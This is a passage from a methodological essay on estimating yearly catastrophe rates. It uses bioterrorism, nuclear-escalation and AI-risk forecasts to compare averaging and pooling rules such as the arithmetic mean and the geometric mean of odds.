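Most of the steps toward an engineered pandemic have no direct counts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how an analyst can proceed without them, using a model with nearly the same form as the worked example. The model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started deliberately by an individual or a group of up to five.

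To estimate the number of people with relevant training, Righetti started from American degree statistics, adjusted them for age and wealth, and scaled the result up to the world. He arrived at about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, with a 90% range from 40,000 to 400,000. The American degree statistics were good, but each adjustment added uncertainty, and the range spans a factor of ten.

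Righetti also needed to know how long a would-be attacker would persist before giving up. He compared case studies of terrorist plots with a survey of experts and forecasters. He also looked at research on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership, but only to check whether his other figures were plausible, since these activities are so different from terrorism. Several of the sources fitted a rule that about half of those who persist for a given time go on to persist for twice as long.

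Righetti multiplied the numbers of people by their chances of technical and practical success and got 89,000 capable actors, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. After he included the chance that a capable actor tries and the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic, the yearly probability was 0.15%, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He rates the evidence for the size of the population as high, and the evidence for how many people would try as low. Evidence is likely to be better for N than for p in other models too, since institutions record people's training but not their intentions.

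Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. Their median was 0.1% a year, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. Their median is close to Righetti's result, but it does not independently confirm his because the reviewers worked from his report and model.

### The Persuasion Tournament

When there are no similar cases to draw on, analysts rely on judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part from June to October 2022. Clancy (2024) describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then debated the questions and revised their forecasts, first in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in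 mixed groups. They saw what other groups had argued before revising their forecasts a final time.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which they could score without waiting until 2100.

Clancy reports the median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. To compare them with a hazard rate, we can convert them into average yearly rates. If P₁ is the cumulative risk at one date and P₂ the cumulative risk at a later date, the average rate between the two dates is ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] divided by the number of years between them.

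| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by end of 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Risk by end of 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Risk by end of 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Yearly rate, 2023–2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Yearly rate, 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| Yearly rate, 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The conversion is approximate, because the median forecaster for 2030 may not be the median forecaster for 2050. The 2030 forecast is the most useful for estimating the current hazard rate, and the groups differ on it by a factor of five. Their implied rates after 2050 are almost the same, so nearly all of their disagreement about the century concerns the years before 2050.

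The experts and superforecasters disagree more about worse outcomes. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from such technology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, and a yearly risk of dying from it 20 times as high. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) found "minimal convergence of beliefs" across the tournament, despite months of debate.

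A range for the rate should cover both groups' figures, whatever rule the analyst later uses to pool them, because their track records don't show which group forecasts better. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Those questions are also a weak test of judgement about events that have never happened.

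### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, later studied how AI might change the risk of epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots.) Because the question covers one year, the answer is already close to a hazard rate, though for 2028 rather than today.

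The median expert answered 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecasters gave similar answers to the experts, whereas the two groups had disagreed in the tournament. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted stronger safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

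Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Even so, the experts' estimate may still be below 1.5%. Someone who expects a capability in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it in 2026 may picture a world in which AI is advancing unusually fast in every respect. Learning that a particular test was easier than expected might raise the same person's estimate much less.

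A later survey fits this more cautious reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists nearly the same question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because their question also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars in damage, and they surveyed a different panel.

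The answers vary widely around the median. A quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

Parry and colleagues could also check part of their respondents' reasoning against an experiment. A nonprofit research group had given 153 novices eight weeks to learn three basic laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median respondent predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks, and 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists overestimated the novices most, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters came closest with 16% and 8%.

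When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the results, their median for an outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answers. Laboratory skill is one of several factors, so even a good measurement of it narrows the overall estimate only a little. The measurement also goes out of date quickly, because more capable models have since replaced the ones it covers.

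### Nuclear escalation

Expert judgement varies even more on nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops held in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, experts on the countries involved and skilled forecasters. In each workshop they considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

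For each crisis, participants estimated the chance of moving up each step of an escalation ladder: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state. They could also assign probabilities to jumps that skipped steps. They discussed how each step might happen but did not share their estimates, to avoid anchoring on one another's numbers.

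For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of a nuclear strike on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, the average wait for a strike would be about eleven seconds by one participant's numbers and more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe by another's.

Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps, all of which are matters of opinion. In Hellman's chain, only the later ones are. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000, and someone who gives each step 1% gets one in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result.

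Skilled forecasters agreed with the specialists no more than the specialists agreed with one another. The organisers found no relationship between participants' fields and their estimates, but they did find signs of overconfidence. The average participant's estimates implied that, if a crisis ended in a strike on a US state, there was a 70% to 75% chance that it would do so by one particular route. But for every crisis, the participants favoured at least five different routes between them, so a range from a single expert would probably have been much too narrow.

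These probabilities are also conditional on a crisis and cover its whole duration. To turn them into a yearly rate, an analyst would have to multiply them by the number of comparable crises per year, which needs its own estimate and range.

Agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee a well-founded range either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 1,321 AI researchers with those of AI models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, while the middle 90% of the models' answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect that text more than knowledge of the risk. None of these figures is a yearly rate.

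### The shape of the distribution

Within a chosen range, the shape of the distribution can change the result as much as the evidence does. Suppose p, the yearly chance per actor, could lie anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. It works well for a narrow range, such as 13 to 30 days for the length of a crisis. Over a range of four orders of magnitude, the values between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 take up 90% of the interval and so receive 90% of the probability, while everything below one in a million receives 1%. An analyst who chose this distribution to express ignorance would be nearly certain that p is in the upper part of the range.

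A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so here each factor of ten receives 25%. This is a better description of someone who does not know the order of magnitude. If the range runs from a to b, the probability density at x is 1/(x ln(b/a)). To find the mean, we multiply this by x and integrate from a to b. The x cancels, and

mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a).

When b is much larger than a, the mean is roughly b divided by the logarithm of the ratio. It therefore depends strongly on the upper end of the range and weakly on the lower end:

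| Range for p | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 92,000 |
| Upper end ten times higher | 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 11,500 |
| Lower end ten times lower | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 115,000 |

Raising the upper end of the range tenfold multiplies the mean by eight, while lowering the lower end tenfold reduces the mean by only a fifth. An analyst who picks round numbers for both ends should therefore put most of their effort into justifying the upper one.

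A lognormal distribution, by contrast, tails off gradually. If it is fitted to a 90% range from L to U, its base-10 logarithm has a mean midway between log₁₀ L and log₁₀ U, and a standard deviation equal to the distance between them divided by 3.29. The analyst must make sure that L and U are the 5% and 95% points, because treating them as absolute limits would cut off the upper tail, which contributes much of the mean.

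A lognormal can fit opinions poorly because it is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, and opinions often are not. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 60 times the lower quartile, but the upper quartile was only about three times the median. A lognormal fitted to the median and the lower quartile would have put the upper quartile at 18% a year, compared with the 1% that respondents gave.

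A lognormal distribution gives no probability to a value of exactly zero, which some AI researchers gave as their answer in the survey on existential risk. Some may have rounded down. But if the catastrophe might be impossible, that possibility needs its own probability, with a lognormal covering the remaining cases.

For a probability with data from repeated trials, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. If something happened in k of n trials, and every probability seemed equally likely beforehand, the mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Barrett and colleagues used this formula with k = 0 for alarms that never reached the president. For Mythos 5, with nine occurrences in 43 runs, the distribution has a mean of 22% and a 90% range from 13% to 33%. The range should be wider, because the calculation treats the runs as independent and some built on others.

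With no trials, this beta distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, like the one Barrett and colleagues used for the probability of a decision to launch in a crisis. It puts 90% of the probability above 10%, which would be absurd for the yearly chance that a given scientist kills a tenth of humanity.

### Ranges for the worked example

Both parameters of the worked example are uncertain by large factors, and neither has trials behind it, so we give each a lognormal distribution. The logarithm (to base 10) of N has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The logarithm of p has a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The ends of a 90% range lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which gives:

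| Parameter | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| N, capable actors today | 1,000 | about 100 to 10,000 |
| p, yearly chance per actor | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 21 million to 1 in 48,000 |

The range for p is the wider of the two because p combines the chance of a serious attempt with the chance that the attempt kills at least 10% of humanity. If these chances are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, so standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4 in the logarithms would give a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the logarithm of p. We also treat N and p as independent of each other. This assumption needs testing because a technique that spreads to more people may also reach a different kind of person.

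These ranges are illustrative and did not come from a panel of experts. A comparison with published estimates suggests that they are too pessimistic. The two medians multiply to 0.1% a year, slightly less than Righetti's 0.15%, but he assumes about 90 times as many actors, each about 60 times less likely to cause the event. His event is also far smaller. In his model, an epidemic that takes hold kills between 100,000 and 10 million people in 90% of cases, whereas the worked example requires about 800 million deaths. The tournament's superforecasters put the rate for an engineered pathogen that kills 1% of humanity at about 0.03% a year until 2030. That is less than a third of the worked example's middle value, which is for a catastrophe ten times as deadly.

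## Averaging the rate over the ranges

Because N and p each have a range, the worked example gives a range of possible hazard rates, with a middle value of 0.1% a year. The chance of the catastrophe now, taking into account our uncertainty about N and p, is the arithmetic mean of the possible rates. That mean is 1.42% a year, about 14 times the middle value.

### Why today's rate is the arithmetic mean

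Suppose the true rate could be λ₁, λ₂ and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. If the true rate is λ₁, the catastrophe happens during the next short interval dt with probability λ₁dt. Since we don't know which rate is true, we weight each of these chances by the probability of that rate:

P(catastrophe in dt) = w₁λ₁dt + w₂λ₂dt + … = E[λ]·dt.

E[λ] is the expected value of λ, or the arithmetic mean rate. Dividing by dt gives the current hazard rate for someone with our information. For a continuous range of rates, an integral replaces the sum. The derivation uses only the rule that the probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely that situation is. It does not depend on caution or any other attitude to risk.

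If a million civilisations each had a hazard rate drawn at random from the distribution in the worked example, about 39 of them would suffer the catastrophe on the first day (a million times the average rate of 1.42%, divided by 365). Someone who used the middle rate of 0.1% would expect fewer than three. We are like one of these civilisations, but we do not know which one.

### The calculation in steps

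The Monte Carlo method computes this average by drawing parameter values at random. Barrett and colleagues used it for their fault tree. For the worked example, the steps are:

1. Draw a random number z₁ from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and set N = 10^(3 + 0.6·z₁).
2. Draw a second number z₂ in the same way and set p = 10^(−6 + 0.8·z₂).
3. Multiply N by p to get one possible rate.
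4. Repeat many times, keeping every rate.
5. Add up the rates and divide by the number of draws.

If z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.5, for instance, N is about 4,000, p is about one in 400,000, and the rate is 1% a year. An analyst with several rival models would start each draw by picking one at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility.

The number of draws matters more than usual because a few very high rates contribute much of the sum. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 percentage points, nearly half the mean. It falls to 0.2 points with 10,000 draws and 0.02 points with a million. Two runs of 1,000 draws could give means of 0.9% and 1.8% by chance alone.

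This example also has an exact answer to check against. Because N and p are independent, the base-10 logarithm of λ has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. In natural logarithms the standard deviation σ is 2.303, so the mean rate is 0.001 × exp(σ²/2) = 0.0142.

### Why best guesses give the wrong answer

The obvious shortcut is to multiply the best guess for N by the best guess for p. This gives only the middle rate of 0.1% a year, and a simpler version of the example shows what goes wrong. Suppose N is either 100 or 10,000 with equal probability, and p is either one in 10 million or one in 100,000. The four combinations are equally likely:

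| | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 0.001% a year | 0.1% a year |
| N = 10,000 | 0.1% a year | 10% a year |

The average is 2.6% a year, and the bottom right-hand cell accounts for 98% of it. That cell and the top left-hand cell are equally far from the best guess on a logarithmic scale, but the bottom right-hand cell is 9.9 percentage points above the best guess, while the top left-hand cell is only 0.099 points below it.

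Multiplying the arithmetic means of the two parameters gives the correct average rate in this model. In the full example, the mean of N is about 2,600 and the mean of p is about 5.5 in a million, and their product is again 1.42%. This method would fail if N tended to be high when p was high, as in a crisis, when alarm rates and launch probabilities are both high. It also fails for quantities that are not simple products, such as the chance of getting through a century.

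### What each average is for

The arithmetic mean is one of several averages of the same possible rates, and they differ by a factor of up to 200:

| Average | Rate per year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.007% | Which known rate would give the same average waiting time? |
| Geometric mean and median | 0.1% | Which rate is as likely to be too low as too high? |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.42% | How likely is the catastrophe now, per unit of time? |

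The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of 1/λ. It is so low because a few draws with tiny rates have enormous waiting times, and it suits questions about how long civilisation will last. The median, 0.1%, is useful for describing what rate an analyst considers typical. But an insurer who based a premium on 0.1% would lose money on average, because the premium would not cover cases where the rate is much higher.

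About 87% of the draws are below the arithmetic mean of 1.42%. An analyst can therefore consistently hold that the true rate is probably below 1.42% and that the current hazard rate is 1.42%. The first statement is about which possible rate is true, and the second is about the chance of the catastrophe.

### A quarter of the mean from one draw in 740

The highest 1% of draws, with rates above about 21% a year, account for 49% of the arithmetic mean. About one draw in 740 has a rate above one event a year, and these draws account for 24% of the mean. A rate of one event a year could come from, for example, 30,000 capable actors who each have a one in 30,000 chance of causing an event in a given year.

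We can calculate these shares by weighting each draw by its rate. For a lognormal distribution, this weighting shifts the bell curve of log₁₀ λ to the right by 2.303 times its variance, without changing its width. Here the centre moves from −3 to −0.70. A rate of one a year has a logarithm of zero, which is three standard deviations above the original centre but only 0.70 above the new one, so 24% of the shifted curve lies above that rate.

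Rates this high make the mean rate a poor guide to the chance over a full year. A draw with a rate of ten a year adds ten to the sum of the rates, but its chance of catastrophe within the year can't exceed 100%. The chance over the first year is the average of 1 − exp(−λ) over all draws, which is 1.09%. This is lower than the mean rate of 1.42% because the mean is a rate at this moment, and the worlds with very high rates are likely to suffer the catastrophe early in the year. For planning over the next twelve months, 1.09% is the right figure.

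### Pooling several people's forecasts

So far, a single analyst has averaged over their own uncertainty. Combining different answers from several people is a different problem. In a Monte Carlo calculation, only one of the possible rates can be correct, and the analyst has already given each a probability. Several forecasters, however, may each be partly right, and they may have seen the same evidence or different evidence.

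The arithmetic mean and the median can both serve as pooling rules. A third rule uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of odds for n forecasters is

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

where o₁ to oₙ are their odds. The pooled probability is O/(1 + O). For small probabilities, this is almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves.

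The choice of average makes little difference when forecasters roughly agree. In her review of estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez used four figures: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.10%, their median is 0.90%, and their geometric mean of odds gives 0.84%. The tournament's rates for an engineered pandemic up to 2030 were 0.03% a year from superforecasters and 0.15% from experts, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.09% and a geometric mean of 0.07%. But in one of the Carnegie Endowment's invented crises, the estimates differed by 20 orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean of the highest and lowest estimates would be half the highest, and their geometric mean would be a ten-billionth of the highest.

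### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on forecasting and AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. His main evidence is a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which compared pooling rules on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A later comparison used about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and gave more weight to recent forecasts. The average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean.

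Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean discards information from extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with privileged information puts it at one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and would still be about 5% if the insider had said one in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

His theoretical argument concerns new evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled estimate is 9.5% whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, it is 26.8% if they update first and 34.7% if they pool first. Statisticians call getting the same result in either order "external Bayesianity", because a group that does so behaves like a single person who reasons by Bayes' rule.

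The discrepancy disappears, however, if the evidence also changes how much we trust each forecaster. The forecaster who said 10% gave the new evidence a higher probability than the one who said 0.1%. If we first think that one of the two is right but have no idea which, their weights start equal, and Bayes' rule changes them to about 65% for the first and 35% for the second. Averaging the updated forecasts with these weights gives 34.7%, the same as pooling first. The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule as long as the weights change too, whereas Sevilla's property assumes that they stay fixed.

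The geometric rule's success with real forecasters also has a good explanation. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that argues for the arithmetic mean, simulated well-calibrated experts who had followed the same stream of news up to different times, without anyone knowing who had the latest news. Forecasts tend to become more extreme as an event approaches, so an extreme forecast was more likely to be a recent one. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than the arithmetic mean does, and it did better in most of the simulations. This explanation fits elections and treaty negotiations, but it is harder to apply to the hazard rate for an engineered pandemic, because a very low estimate may come from omitting a cause.

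### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, whose estimates of existential risk appear above, objects to using the geometric rule when the probability will inform a decision. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a certain value of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability. One expert puts the probability at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. Ord thinks the person should take the gamble.

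He then lowers the second expert's figure to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but with the geometric mean the gamble would be a bad choice even if the prize were a thousand times larger. If the second expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the prize or the first expert's figure. He makes the same point with a holiday rental. One surveyor puts the chance that the building will collapse on any given night at 50%, and another at one in ten trillion. Nobody should sleep there, yet the geometric rule gives a chance of about one in three million.

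Some readers replied that a careful expert would never give one of those answers unless something had gone badly wrong, and that a person willing to stake money on one in ten trillion must have some knowledge to support it. Ord answered that scientists often do report such numbers, because they run a model, get a tiny probability, and pass it on without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. His reply applies especially to catastrophe estimates, many of which come from models that leave out some causes.

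Another objection to the geometric rule is that pooling each event separately can change the total, even when all the forecasters agree on it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds assigns about 32.5% to each event, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. The gap can be far larger for small rates. Suppose one forecaster puts the rate of engineered pandemics at 1% a year and the rate of nuclear war at 0.01%, and another reverses these figures. Both put the total at 1.01% a year. Pooling each cause geometrically gives 0.1% twice, a total of 0.2%, while arithmetic pooling gives 1.01%.

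The arithmetic mean can mislead badly too. Another commenter on the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the arithmetic mean is one in 100, which makes tickets look worth buying. Someone replied with the same numbers but asked whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out how rarely a random sequence of that length would occur, and the tenth checks a database and finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it. The tenth person's estimate should be ignored for the lottery but should replace the other nine for the virus.

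Ord concedes that no formula can settle such cases, because the right answer may lie outside the range of the forecasts. He imagines a jack, a queen and a king dealt to three players, with the highest card winning. The first two players each look at their own card and report a 50% chance that the third player will win. Neither can have the king, so the third player is certain to win. To combine forecasts properly, one has to know how the forecasters arrived at them.

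Sevilla accepts much of this. He recommends the arithmetic mean for models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for forecasters who have each weighed all the considerations. When poorly calibrated outliers can't be excluded, he suggests a rule that is less sensitive to them, such as the median. This division is sensible, and it supports using the arithmetic mean for most hazard-rate work, because large disagreements there usually come from different models of the danger. The evidence for the geometric mean also comes from resolved questions, whereas the rates here are small and concern unprecedented events.

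### The method's origin in the Fermi paradox

The best-known example of how point estimates can hide uncertainty comes from astronomy. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) examined the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The factors include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, and the average lifetime of a civilisation. Many scientists had used a single best guess for each factor and got a large number, which made it seem paradoxical that we have detected no other civilisations.

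In a toy example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability that such a galaxy is empty would then be less than one in 10⁴³. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

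The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the factors are independent and their means are unchanged. When the factors are uncertain, much of that expectation comes from a minority of crowded galaxies, and many galaxies have no civilisations.

They used two methods for the real equation. In the first, they collected published estimates for each factor, picked one at random for each, and multiplied them to get what they call a synthetic point estimate. Repeating this many times gave a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. In the second, they assigned their own ranges, including an enormous one for the origin of life. This gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of a number below one.

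A mean of 27 million civilisations is compatible with a good chance of being alone. If the expected number of civilisations is n, the probability that there are none is about exp(−n), so the probability of an empty galaxy is the average of exp(−n) over the possible values of n. Low values of n contribute most to this average. The survival probability in the worked example is likewise the average of exp(−λt) over the possible rates.

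For a short period, exp(−λt) is almost 1 − λt, so the chance of catastrophe depends almost entirely on the arithmetic mean of λ. But over a century, the worked example gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, compared with 76% if the rate were known to be 1.42% a year. The work on the Fermi paradox is therefore a reason not to use today's mean rate for the distant future, but it gives no reason to replace the mean as an estimate of today's rate.

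### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist writing as Froolow, applied synthetic point estimates to AI in his essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He wrote it for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once artificial general intelligence had been invented. The Future Fund had said that an argument for a figure below 3% would greatly change its priorities. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker, gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in its own contest, noting that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

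Froolow started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which several things must all happen before AI permanently disempowers humanity. For example, people must have strong incentives to build the relevant systems, and systems that seek power must succeed in taking it. The model gives the probability of a single transition rather than a yearly rate, but the same questions about averages apply.

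He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk and asked each for the probability of each of six steps, given the steps before it. When he pooled the answers to each question and multiplied the six results, he got 18.7%. He then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. Slightly more than half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

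Froolow argues that the figures are low because the probabilities are multiplied together. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% can't raise that. He concludes that AI researchers had been overestimating the risk because they reasoned from typical answers and ignored the uncertainty around those answers.

Froolow's critics accepted his simulation but objected to how he averaged the results. He described the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. If so, the derivation at the start of this section applies, and the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 9.65%. One reader pointed out that the 1.6% figure is inconsistent with Froolow's own distribution, which gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability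 of catastrophe.

Another critic proposed tossing a fair coin to decide whether a second coin will be biased 99% toward heads or 99% toward tails. Before either toss, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10% for heads and the same for tails, so the two probabilities sum to about 20% instead of 100%. Froolow answered that he had used the geometric mean of odds, which gives the correct 50%.

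The critic then offered a case where the geometric mean of odds also fails. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your true chance of winning is 25%, so you gain $5 on average and should accept. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11. It gave the right answer in the two-coin case only because 1% and 99% are equally far from even odds.

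Froolow did not strongly defend the 1.6%. He had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and thought readers should stop looking for one number. For example, you buy a house and learn that the local risk of an electrical fire is about 10% a year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by a certain Smith have a 50% risk and all others have 1%. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. No house has a 10% risk, and owners of Smith's houses should act differently from other owners, so the most valuable thing you can do is find out who wired yours.

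He is right that the distribution matters for choosing what to investigate. But until you find out, the chance of a fire in your house over the coming year is still 10%, and that is the number an insurer would use. Investigation helps only if the distribution describes facts that somebody could discover, and Froolow's survey does not show that it does. One respondent might answer 50% because success depends on an unpredictable accident. Another might answer 50% because the technical problem is either easy or nearly hopeless and nobody knows which. Research could settle the matter only for the second respondent, but the survey does not distinguish between the two.

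The synthetic forecasts also depend on a less discussed assumption. Froolow picked each step's answer from a different person, so he assumed that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. When he instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the geometric mean of odds was 2.3% and the arithmetic mean was 17.3%, nearly twice the arithmetic mean from the mixed answers. Separately, when he removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so the headline result depended heavily on a few very optimistic replies.

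### Pooling inputs and averaging outcomes

The critic who proposed the bets also suggested a compromise. Analysts would use geometric pooling to combine experts' raw estimates of each input, such as the number of capable actors. They would then turn each pooled estimate into a distribution wide enough to express the remaining uncertainty, run these distributions through the model, and use the arithmetic mean of the results for decisions.

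This method is consistent with the evidence that geometric pooling works well for forecasters, and it still gives the correct final probability. If three experts put p at one in 10 million, one in a million and one in 100,000, the pooled centre is one in a million. The distribution around that centre then accounts for the possibility that the highest estimate is right.

The width of the pooled distribution is hard to set because geometric pooling can hide disagreement. Suppose two analysts each give a lognormal distribution for the hazard rate, with medians of 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Both have the spread of the worked example, a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The geometric pool of two distributions is the square root of the product of their densities, rescaled so that the total probability is one. Here it is a lognormal with a median of 0.1% and the same spread as each analyst's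 distribution, so the analysts' 25-fold disagreement adds nothing to the uncertainty. Its mean is 1.42%, compared with 3.7% for an equal mixture of the two distributions. Anyone who follows the compromise should therefore widen the pooled distribution when the experts disagree, or use the mixture.

### The objection from the tail

The arithmetic mean is the right average, but it depends heavily on the part of the distribution we know least about. The 90% ranges for N and p rest on some kind of judgement, but nobody gave an opinion on the highest 1% of rates, which account for half of the mean. Those rates follow from the lognormal shape, which was chosen partly for convenience. If the standard deviation of log₁₀ p were 1.0 instead of 0.8, the median would stay at 0.1% a year but the mean would rise from 1.42% to 3.7%. It seems odd to base a plan on a number so sensitive to an assumption few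 people could defend.

Switching to the median would make the estimate more stable but would not add any knowledge of the danger. If there is a 1% chance that the rate is above 21% a year, that possibility contributes to the risk whichever average the analyst reports. The mean's sensitivity reflects ignorance about whether such high rates are possible, and better evidence on that question would change the estimate most.

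The objection does hold for tails that come only from the formula. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean partly on the ground that a probability can't exceed 1, so no single unreliable source can move the average of many probabilities very far. A rate has no upper limit, so one draw of 50 catastrophes a year adds as much to the mean as 50,000 draws of 0.1% a year. Averaging the chance of a catastrophe over the next year instead of the rate restores the limit and lowers the mean from 1.42% to 1.09%.

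Removing every draw with a rate above one event a year leaves a mean of 1.07%. Removing every draw with a rate above 10% a year leaves a mean of 0.55%, still more than five times the median. Absurdly high rates therefore widen the gap between the mean and the best guess, but they do not account for all of it.

A cut-off at 10% is arbitrary. A better reason to doubt the highest rates is that no pandemic has killed a tenth of humanity in the past few years. If the rate had been above one a year over that time, one almost certainly would have. The ranges for N and p do not yet take this into account.

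## What years without a catastrophe do to the estimate

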